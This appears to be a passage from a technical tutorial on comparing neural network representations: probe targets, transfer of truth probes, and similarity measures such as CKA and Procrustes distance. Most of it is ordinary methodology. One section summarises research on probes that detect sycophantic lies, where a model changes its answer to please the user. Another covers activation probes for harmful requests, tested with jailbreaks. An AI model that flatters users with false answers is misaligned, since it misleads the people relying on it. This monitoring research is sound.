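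The opposite problem arises when two representations have the same class signal but differ in what else they store, as in $A = (3c,\; s)$ and $B = (3c,\; t)$, where one stores the subclass and the other the background. Since $s$ and $t$ are equally random and both independent of $c$, the features and the label have the same joint distribution in $A$ as in $B$. Log loss, margins, learning curves and codelengths depend only on that distribution, so they cannot distinguish $A$ from $B$. With a weight of 1, both have a log loss of 0.07 bits. Both also have a margin of 3, and DirectProbe finds two clusters at a distance of 6 in each. On finite samples, the learning curves and codelengths can differ only by chance, and more data would shrink these differences.

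Selectivity is also the same for $A$ and $B$ if the control task gives every input its own random label, since no probe can then beat 50% on new inputs. But suppose we follow Hewitt and Liang more closely and draw one random label for each kind of thing (cats, dogs, cars and boats). A linear probe on $A$ can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labellings perfectly and gets 75% on the other two, for an average of 97%. A probe on $B$ can use only whether the input is an animal or an object, and it averages 75%. Selectivity is then 3 points for $A$ and 25 for $B$, so $B$ scores higher because it doesn't encode the subclass.

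## Harder targets

The measures in the previous section keep $c$ as the target, and for that target $A = (3c,\; s)$ and $B = (3c,\; t)$ are statistically identical. A different target can separate them. Suppose the probe has to predict the class and the subclass together, as the pair $(c, s)$. In $A$, each of the four combinations has its own corner of the rectangle, so a linear probe scores 100%. In $B$, the probe still gets $c$ right but predicts $s$ only at chance, so it scores 50%. With $(c, t)$ as the target, $A$ scores 50% and $B$ scores 100%. If the probe has to predict all three variables, both score 50%, because each feature set lacks one of them.

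Researchers mostly make a target harder by splitting its classes more finely, switching to a task with different labels, having the probe predict a number or a whole structure instead of a class, or testing the probe on a new kind of input. Any of these can separate representations with tied accuracy, but which representation scores higher can depend on the target chosen, as $A$ and $B$ show.

### Finer labels

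A finer target turns some of the within-class variance into between-class variance. In $A$, 9 of the 10 units of variance lie between the classes when the target is $c$. When the target is $(c, s)$, all 10 units lie between the classes, because every input coincides with its class average. In $B$, cats and dogs have the same average, so the between-class variance stays at 9. A finer target is therefore sensitive only to the within-class variance that lies between its new classes. In Doimo's ResNet152, the 300-class target captured enough of this variance that accuracy kept rising for more than 25 layers after the animals-versus-objects probe had levelled off.

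Finer labels can also change which encoder looks best. Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, trained linear probes to identify plankton, whose species may differ only by a small spine or a faint internal band. DINOv3's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to the maximum, but on plankton its features did worse than those of a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images. However, the diffusion model had learned from plankton images, so its lead may not extend to other subjects.

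In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) compared a coarse and a fine target on the same kind of input. They gave eight language models text that listed the shapes in an engineering sketch and their dimensions. The coarse target was whether the sketch had too few constraints, the right number or too many, and the fine target was which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two shapes. The scores are macro-F1, an average over classes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

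On the coarse target, probes scored 0.72–0.74 on the trained models and 0.68–0.69 on copies with random weights. On the fine target, training raised the score by 0.17–0.22, roughly four times as much. Anyone using only the coarse target would have concluded that training made little difference. The number of classes may not fully explain the larger gain on the fine target, because the coarse target concerned an entire sketch and the fine one only a pair of shapes.

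### New tasks

A task with different labels can reveal what a network discarded while learning the original ones. For *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with nine loss functions, eight networks per loss. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the last layer before the output, using eight other image datasets.

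Ordinary softmax training scores a class by the dot product of the features and the class's weight vector. Cosine softmax uses the cosine of the angle between them, so the vectors' lengths don't matter. Sigmoid training treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. The table gives average accuracies in percent and an index of class separation on ImageNet.

| Loss | ImageNet | Pets | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap | Cars | Class separation |
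|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 0.349 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 0.427 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 0.641 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 84.7 | 82.2 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 0.845 |

Sigmoid and cosine softmax tie on ImageNet but differ by more than 19 points on Cars, where the task is to identify a car's model. Ordinary softmax has the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses, yet it beats cosine softmax on all eight new datasets.

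Pets barely separates the first three losses, although it has 37 breeds of cat and dog. Kornblith and colleagues found that 25 of these breeds are also ImageNet classes. Simply translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breeds gives 71.2% accuracy. A new dataset is therefore hardly a new task if the network has already learned most of its classes.

### Class separation and transfer

Kornblith and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy to the variance within ImageNet classes. Their class separation index uses the cosine distance between two feature vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them:

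$$R^2_{\text{sep}} = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average distance between any two images, with every class weighted equally. The index is 0 if images of one class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if all images of a class point in the same direction.

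For classes of equal size, the index is the between-class share of the variance after we rescale every row to length 1. If vectors of length 1 have average $\mu$, the average cosine between them is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ and their variance is $1 - \lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The average distance therefore equals the variance, both within a class and over the whole dataset. The index is 0.9 for both $A$ and $B$, so it can't distinguish them either.

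A high index means little variance remains for anything but the training classes. ImageNet has only a few broad classes of car, so a network that pulls all sports cars together also shrinks the differences between their makes. Suppose the second coordinate of $A$ shrinks from $s$ to $\varepsilon s$ and also contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. A probe for $s$ is almost always right when $\varepsilon = 1$, but its accuracy falls to 84% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 69% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A probe for $c$ scores 100% throughout. Without the noise, an unpenalised probe could undo the shrinkage with a larger weight.

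Across the nine losses, class separation and average accuracy on the new datasets had a rank correlation of −0.93. The losses differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence for the explanation because the architecture, the type of loss and the ImageNet score all stayed the same.

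Greater class separation is useful for some purposes. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the ImageNet classifier on only 40,000 images, features with greater separation gave better results, and ordinary softmax features gave the worst. The collapse was also incomplete. Cosine softmax features reached 36.7% accuracy on Cars, far above chance, so they must still contain many distinctions within the ImageNet classes.

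The differences almost disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues trained the whole network on each new task instead of freezing it. Softmax and cosine softmax both reached 91.3% on Cars, and their averages over the eight datasets were 86.2% and 85.1%. The loss functions had mainly affected the last layers, which change a lot during this training. Linear transfer therefore compares networks' existing features, and may be a poor guide to how well the networks adapt to a new task when fully trained on it.

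### Continuous and structured targets

With a continuous target, a probe's score depends on the size of its errors. Suppose that probes on two feature sets recover an object's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, with typical errors of 0.001 and 0.01. These errors differ by a factor of ten, but if the target were only whether the object is in the left or right half, the probes would reach about 99.9% and 99.2% accuracy.

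$R^2$, the usual score for continuous targets, can make this difference even harder to see than accuracy does. Because $R^2$ depends on the squared error, the two probes score 0.99999 and 0.9988 if positions are evenly spread. Near the ceiling, it is better to report the error in the target's own units.

A structured target requires the probe to make many connected decisions at once. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that part-of-speech labels are too easy for comparing language encoders. A dictionary that gives every word its most common label in the training data is right for 86% of English words. They propose dependency parsing instead, in which the probe must find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In "She read the old letter", for example, "old" depends on "letter".

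Their parsing probe passes every word's vector through two small neural networks, one for its role as a head (the word that others depend on) and one for its role as a dependent. It then scores every possible pair,

$$l_{ij} = h_{i,\text{head}}^\top\, W\, h_{j,\text{dep}},$$

and a softmax over $i$ gives the probability that word $i$ is the head of word $j$. Each vector goes through the networks separately, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to be in the vectors already.

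Since these probes aren't linear, a large one could learn much of the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained 50 probes of varying size on each representation and measured each probe's complexity by how well it could fit shuffled labels. They plotted accuracy against complexity, kept the probes for which no other probe was both simpler and more accurate, and reported the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means simpler probes reach higher accuracy. Each cell in the table gives the area for BERT first, then for the fixed word vectors of fastText.

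| Language | Part of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Basque | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| Turkish | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.35 |
| Marathi | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.27 |

Parsing is a better target than part-of-speech tagging for comparing BERT with fastText. It widens BERT's lead in English and Basque, breaks the tie in Finnish and reverses the order in Turkish, though fastText stays ahead on both tasks in Marathi. Parsing is worse for comparing fastText with random vectors. In English, a random vector for each word scores 0.39 on parsing, almost the same as fastText, while on part-of-speech tagging fastText leads by 0.75 to 0.70.

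### Truth probes on shifted data

The target can also stay the same while the test inputs change. A probe may rely on any cue that predicts the label in its training data, and ordinary held-out data usually contains the same cues. Kutluozen and colleagues removed some of these cues by changing the drawing style of their computer-drawn scenes between training and test.

Researchers have used such tests mostly on probes for whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. Negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") revealed differences between these layers. From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUC on negated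 statements was close to 0, meaning the probes consistently ranked false statements above true ones, while probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

An AUC of 0 is much more informative than one of 0.5. The early probes evidently detected whether the city and the country belong together. The truth of a statement also depends on whether it contains "not", and combining the two facts is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute. The model probably combines them only in later layers. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. By the middle layers, the second direction explained more.

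Results for transfer between more varied datasets depend heavily on the scoring method. *How well do truth probes generalise?* covers 18 datasets, eight ways of fitting a probe and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. It reports recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best probe averaged 92.8%.

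That standard is fairly lenient. On a two-way question, guessing recovers 50% of the best probe's accuracy if that probe scores 100%, and 80% if it scores only 62.5%. The fitting method also affects the score. Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts for correlations between features, did better than a simple difference of class averages on the original data but worse on new datasets. A comparison of two feature sets on new datasets therefore has to use the same method for both, because the scores depend on the probe's training as well as the representation.

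Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show that a representation can contain information even when a probe for it fails to transfer. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, truth probes had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes for five types of truth, such as logical, fictional and ethical, also worked well on one another's data. But they almost completely failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the user had asked for false statements, so that a true statement went against the user's expectation. A single linear probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere, which shows that a direction that worked for every type existed, even though training on one type didn't find it.

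Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.98) from the weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the probes for the two datasets and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}.$$

The correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data predicted transfer better than the ordinary cosine between their weight vectors. The cosine had an $R^2$ of only 0.56 because it also counts directions in which the data hardly vary. A probe therefore transfers well to a new dataset when its outputs are similar to those of a probe trained on that dataset. This comparison is useful for explaining a failure to transfer, but it requires labels from the new dataset.

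Removing the misleading cues from the training data may help. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tests whether removing confounders in the answers lets a probe trained on one question-answering dataset work on others. It also lists several recent studies in which probes transferred poorly, including one in which paraphrases and typos affected them.

### Sparse and dense probes for harmful intent

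Shifted data also helped distinguish SAE latents from raw activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect whether a user was asking the language model Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They expected a probe on a few SAE latents to generalise better than a dense probe, which uses all the raw activations and so has more chances to pick up accidental cues.

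The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted test set 3,850. The shifted prompts came from different sources and included harmless requests that sound toxic. Smith and colleagues also added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training, using different ones in the training and shifted test sets. Some prompts paired a harmful request with an instruction that made it harmless, such as an instruction to put the text in capitals.

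The dense probe was nearly perfect on both the original and the shifted data. SAE probes with five or more latents were also nearly perfect on the original data but did worse on the shifted data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations improved the SAE probes but did not close the gap.

The comparison changes both the feature set and the number of variables, so the gap may not come from the SAE alone. In a comment on the post, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. Probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations did slightly worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had lost some relevant information. The dense probe scored near the maximum even on the shifted data, so this test would do little to distinguish it from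 another strong method.

The SAEs also exposed a flaw in the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such formatting differences before comparing the probes. This probably helped the dense probe too, since it could have relied on the same cues.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports, by contrast, that SAE probes using each latent's maximum over the text outperformed probes on raw activations. Its evaluation included small training sets and shifted data. Smith and colleagues found only a small benefit from taking the maximum, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that much of an earlier SAE advantage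 disappeared when the ordinary probe could also use the whole text. Which probe does better may therefore depend on the task and on how each method combines the tokens.

### When the target picks the winner

The reversal between $A$ and $B$ also occurs with real models. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) collected published results for truth probes on Llama-2 13B and 70B, and also trained classifiers on the words and letters of the statements, without a language model. The table gives accuracies in percent.

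| Training data | Test data | 13B | 70B | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish–English translations | 97 | 97 | 49 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 96 | 99 | 50 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 75 | 37 | 35 |
| Comparisons with "larger" | Comparisons with "smaller" | 7 | 55 | 0 |

The models tie on the first test, but the smaller model leads by 38 points on the third and the larger one leads by 48 on the fourth. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have reported that either model represents truth more generally, depending on which one they ran. Some of the difference may also come from the layers chosen for the probes, since Poulis and colleagues found that transfer to negated statements varied strongly by layer.

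A researcher can guard against this by fixing the targets before seeing any scores and giving a reason for each. If the features are meant to identify species, species labels are the right target, even if they favour one encoder. Without such a purpose, it's better to use many targets and report each score separately, because an average can hide how encoders differ on individual targets. For example, $A$ and $B$ both average 83% over $c$, $s$ and $t$.

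The separate scores show whether the representations rank in the same order across targets. Softmax features beat cosine softmax features on all eight of Kornblith and colleagues' new datasets, which is good evidence that softmax features are more useful for image classification in general. The order of softmax and sigmoid features reverses on Pets, so it depends on the task. Testing many targets also requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

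### Label noise and input-only baselines

Finer distinctions are harder to label correctly, so a harder target can have a lower ceiling. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong at random. A probe with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a.$$

If 10% of labels are randomly wrong, a perfect probe scores 90%, and probes with true accuracies of 98% and 95% score 88.4% and 86%. The gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, while the sampling error grows. Systematic label errors can do more harm, because a probe that reproduces the annotators' mistakes is scored as correct. In their study of engineering sketches, Liang and colleagues note that their rule for counting constraints can mislabel sketches with redundant constraints, which may partly explain why scores on the coarse target levelled off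 near 0.73.

For a two-class target, only the labels of items on which the two probes disagree need rechecking, because correcting any other label changes both scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

The input itself can also make a hard-looking target easy. Garg calls the score attainable from a chosen set of simple inputs the floor, and the score attainable from the full input the ceiling. If the floor is $f$, the ceiling is $g$ and a probe on the representation scores $r$, then the probe recovers a share

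$$\frac{r - f}{g - f}$$

of the room between them. In the table of truth probes, wording alone is at chance on the first two tests, so it can't explain accuracies of 96% or more. Yet when Garg trained and tested the wording classifiers on the same number comparisons, they scored 97–99%. In that case, the shifted data gives much better evidence than the original data.

Probes don't always score further above the floor on finer targets. Garg reanalysed probes that predict the coordinates of places from their names. For places around the world, letter sequences in the names gave an $R^2$ of 0.61, and the probes recovered 63–77% of the remaining room. For places within New York City, the letter sequences gave 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on a small Llama-2 model and 0.36 on a large one. The names often contain a borough or a number, so the larger model's higher score may only mean those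 cues are easier to read from its activations.

The floor also depends on the kind of classifier. For the eight relations between shapes, Liang and colleagues got 0.37 with a linear classifier on the raw dimensions and about 0.70 with boosted decision trees. A linear probe on the trained language models' activations scored about the same as the trees. The activations therefore made the relations easier to decode linearly than the raw dimensions did, but there was no sign that they contained information the input lacked.

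The best score that any probe could achieve from the input can also change when the data shifts. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, each with a known sampling error, when the true effect also varied between studies by an unknown amount. A probe for the total statistical weight of the studies had an $R^2$ of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on shifted data, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the room that the probe recovered hardly changed (0.78 before and 0.82 after), so the drop in $R^2$ doesn't by itself show that the representation was damaged.

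Two feature sets computed from the same inputs have the same floor and ceiling, so rescaling their scores can't change their order. Rescaling does show whether the target leaves room for a meaningful difference. Garg's wording classifiers predicted the age, gender, education and social status of role-played chatbot users with 92–98% accuracy, and published probes on a language model's activations scored 94–98%. On those conversations, two probes could differ by only a few points in how much accuracy they add beyond the wording, however detailed the labels.

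## Similarity measured over all inputs

Similarity measures, unlike harder targets, need no labels. Given two representations of the same inputs, they measure how far inputs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. If two representations have the same probe accuracy but low similarity, they differ in some way that probe accuracy doesn't reflect. The similarity score doesn't indicate which representation is better.

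### Linear CKA step by step

A widely used measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations of the same $n$ inputs, possibly with different numbers of columns.

1. Subtract each column's average, so that every feature has a mean of zero.
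2. Form the $n \times n$ matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $X$. It is large when the two inputs differ from the average input in the same direction, and negative when they differ in opposite directions.
3. Multiply $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if the same pairs of inputs are alike in both representations.
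4. Divide by the sizes of $K$ and $L$, so that the overall scale of the activations doesn't matter.

The result is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially the angle between $K$ and $L$. More exactly, it is the cosine of that angle if we read each matrix as one long list of numbers. CKA is 1 when $K$ and $L$ are proportional, and 0 when no feature in $X$ correlates with any feature in $Y$.

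For $A = (3c,\; s)$, the entry of $K$ for two inputs is $9cc' + ss'$, which the subclass hardly affects. The entry is 10 for two cats, 8 for a cat and a dog, and −8 or −10 for an animal and an object.

Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a nonlinear similarity function, called a kernel. Kornblith and colleagues mostly used the linear version because a common nonlinear kernel gave similar results.

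### Why CKA depends on scale

CKA stays the same if we rotate or reflect a representation, reorder its features, or multiply all its activations by one number. Other invertible linear maps usually change it. For example, CKA between $A$ and its rescaled version $(0.1c,\; s)$ is only 0.12, although an unpenalised linear probe has the same best accuracy on both for every target.

This sensitivity is deliberate. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that looks for maximally correlated directions in two representations, gives a score that doesn't change under any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same score to all representations that have at least as many features as inputs, if their rows are linearly independent, because a linear map can turn any such representation into any other.

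"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that the scale of activations along each direction carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different random starting weights tend to share their largest principal components. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) could match the corresponding layers of such networks, while earlier measures often failed.

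### Representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions with each other and with models. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each representation, then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats RSA and linear CKA as closely related, since both compare matrices with one entry per pair of inputs. If the distances are squared Euclidean, centring the distance matrix gives $K$ up to a constant factor, and RSA then differs from linear CKA mainly in using rank correlation.

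Procrustes distance measures how well one representation fits the other after the best possible rotation or reflection $R$:

$$d = \min_R \lVert X - YR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one representation has fewer features, we can add columns of zeros to it. If we centre both representations and scale them so that $\lVert X\rVert_F = \lVert Y\rVert_F = 1$, the distance lies between 0 and 2.

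*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. CKA can therefore detect differences that a probe for one target misses, but the average can also hide a difference that matters for only a few targets. Agreement between readouts also doesn't show that two networks compute in the same way, and *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that these similarity measures were never meant to show this.

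### Tied probes on dissimilar features

Shkolnikov (2026) compared CKA with probe scores for frozen vision models. Linear probes, trained on 6,400 photographs of hands and tested on 1,600, predicted how far each finger was bent. The probes on five encoders had an $R^2$ between 0.547 and 0.559, and equivalence tests placed every pair within 0.03.

Shkolnikov then computed CKA for all 28 pairs of eight encoders. The rank correlation between CKA and the difference in probe score was 0.03 (p = 0.88). The table shows the least and most similar pairs.

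| Encoders | CKA | Difference in $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 and CLIP | 0.412 | 0.008 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 0.881 | 0.033 |

Shkolnikov's explanation is that the target has only five dimensions, while the larger encoders' features have 1,024, so very different representations can support equally good linear readouts of the same five numbers.

The correlation is weak evidence because the eight encoders' scores spanned only 0.08 in $R^2$, which leaves little variation to correlate with CKA, and because pairs that share an encoder aren't independent. The comparison between SigLIP 2 and CLIP doesn't depend on this correlation. Their probe scores are almost equal, but their CKA of 0.412 suggests that they organise the images quite differently.

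Encoders with tied scores on one target can differ on another. SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 scored 0.559 and 0.556 on hands, but 0.455 and 0.607 on head orientation. Encoders with a high CKA can also score differently. DINOv3 led DINOv2 by 0.21 in predicting gaze direction, although the pair had the highest CKA of all. Shkolnikov computed CKA on the photographs of hands, and similarity on one set of images may not extend to another.

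### Scores for unrelated representations

To interpret a CKA of 0.412, we need to know what unrelated representations would score. With a limited number of inputs, the answer isn't zero. If two representations each have $d$ independent features of equal variance and nothing in common, their CKA is on average about

$$\frac{d}{n + d}.$$

Chance similarity is about 0.5 when there are as many features as inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines methods that use CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another, and mentions one that uses only 200 inputs. For 200 inputs and 4,096 features, the formula gives 0.95. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. For 8,000 images and 1,024 features, the baseline is at most about 0.11, so if Shkolnikov used the whole image set, chance similarity explains little of the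 0.412.

Much of the bias comes from the entries of $K$ and $L$ that compare an input with itself, which are always large. Debiased CKA leaves these entries out and applies a further correction, which removes most of the false similarity in the experiments of *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. Some bias always remains, because neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an estimator that is correct on average, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*. The squared distance between the two centred similarity matrices does have such an estimator, and the estimator's typical error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and features grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that this distance is a better measure in general.

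Another solution is to estimate the baseline directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of $Y$ so that they no longer correspond to the rows of $X$, recompute the similarity, and repeat this 200 times. If $\tau$ is the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

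When researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, they must compute the shuffled scores with the same search, because deeper models have more pairs and therefore more matches by chance.

Earlier work found that vision and language models become more similar as they improve, but calibration weakens part of the evidence. Gröger and colleagues reanalysed 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, which means that much of the trend in CKA came from the models being wider and deeper. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours.

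Shuffling only tests whether two representations have anything in common. Two feature sets that both separate animals from objects will pass easily, even if they share nothing else.

### Large directions and distant points

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, use a form of CKA that shows which parts of a representation determine the score. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal component of $X$, and $u_i$ the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let $\lambda'_j$ and $u'_j$ be the same quantities for $Y$. Then

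$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda'_j\, (u_i^\top u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j {\lambda'_j}^2}}.$$

CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances. If the first component has ten times the variance of the second in both representations, agreement on the first counts a hundred times as much as agreement on the second. When the first component holds nearly all the variance in both representations, CKA is approximately the squared cosine between $u_1$ and $u'_1$.

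This happens in real networks. Large image classifiers often have long runs of layers with very high CKA, and Nguyen and colleagues traced these runs to a small group of images that produced huge activations. The images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from different starting weights. Removing the most extreme 10% of images made the pattern disappear in all three networks they examined, and removing 1% was enough in one of them.

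The Qwen activations that Delisle and Tan studied also have almost all their variance along one direction. An SAE reconstruction that preserved this direction but lost a third of the remaining variance would still have a CKA close to 1 with the original activations.

CKA can also be low for representations that a classifier would treat the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when some inputs stay in place and the rest move together in one direction. Let $\rho$ be the share that stays, $m$ the average of those inputs, and $\lambda_i$ the variances along the principal components. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

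$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

Suppose we move every input in $A$ with $s = +1$ far along the second coordinate. Half the inputs stay in place, so the first factor is 1. The inputs that stay have average $(0, -1)$, so the second factor is 1/10, and the third is $\sqrt{100/82} \approx 1.10$. CKA therefore falls towards 0.11, while a probe for $c$ still scores 100% because the first coordinate hasn't changed.

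In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Davari and colleagues moved the representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations dropped to almost zero, although one linear classifier could label both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

Davari and colleagues could also raise the score. By adding a CKA target to the training loss, they raised the CKA between a network's first and last layers to a high value with only a slight loss of accuracy. This training moved part of one class far away from everything else. Davari and colleagues say that such changes may not occur in many applications, and they advise using several measures rather than abandoning CKA. A scatter plot of the first two principal components would probably reveal an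 extreme case.

### Tests of the measures

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked whether similarity measures detect changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

The sensitivity test deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. The change counted as detected once it exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. A sentiment probe scored 80% on the full representation, compared with 50% for guessing.

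| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA detected little of the damage because the deleted components had little variance. Deleting $s$ from $A$ gives a similar result on a small scale. The CKA with the original is 0.994, or 0.6% below its maximum of 1. The Procrustes distance is more sensitive because it depends on the singular values rather than their squares. It is 0.10, or 5% of its range.

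Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to important directions, was the most sensitive measure but failed the specificity test. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did best on the specificity test, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

Differences between seeds can reflect real differences in behaviour, however. Ding and colleagues also examined 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy varied widely on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words. A model's distance from the best model, measured only on ordinary sentences, correlated with its loss of accuracy on the difficult ones. The rank correlations were 0.57 for projection-weighted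 CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. Similarity therefore helped to distinguish models with similar accuracy on ordinary data. The correlations were weaker on two other sets of difficult sentences, where none exceeded 0.25.

The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, ICLR 2025) extended such tests to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Some of its six tests compare similarity with differences in the models' predictions. Others check whether a measure can distinguish groups of models trained differently, for example on real or random labels. No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first overall for language models, but eighth for vision models and eleventh for models of graphs.

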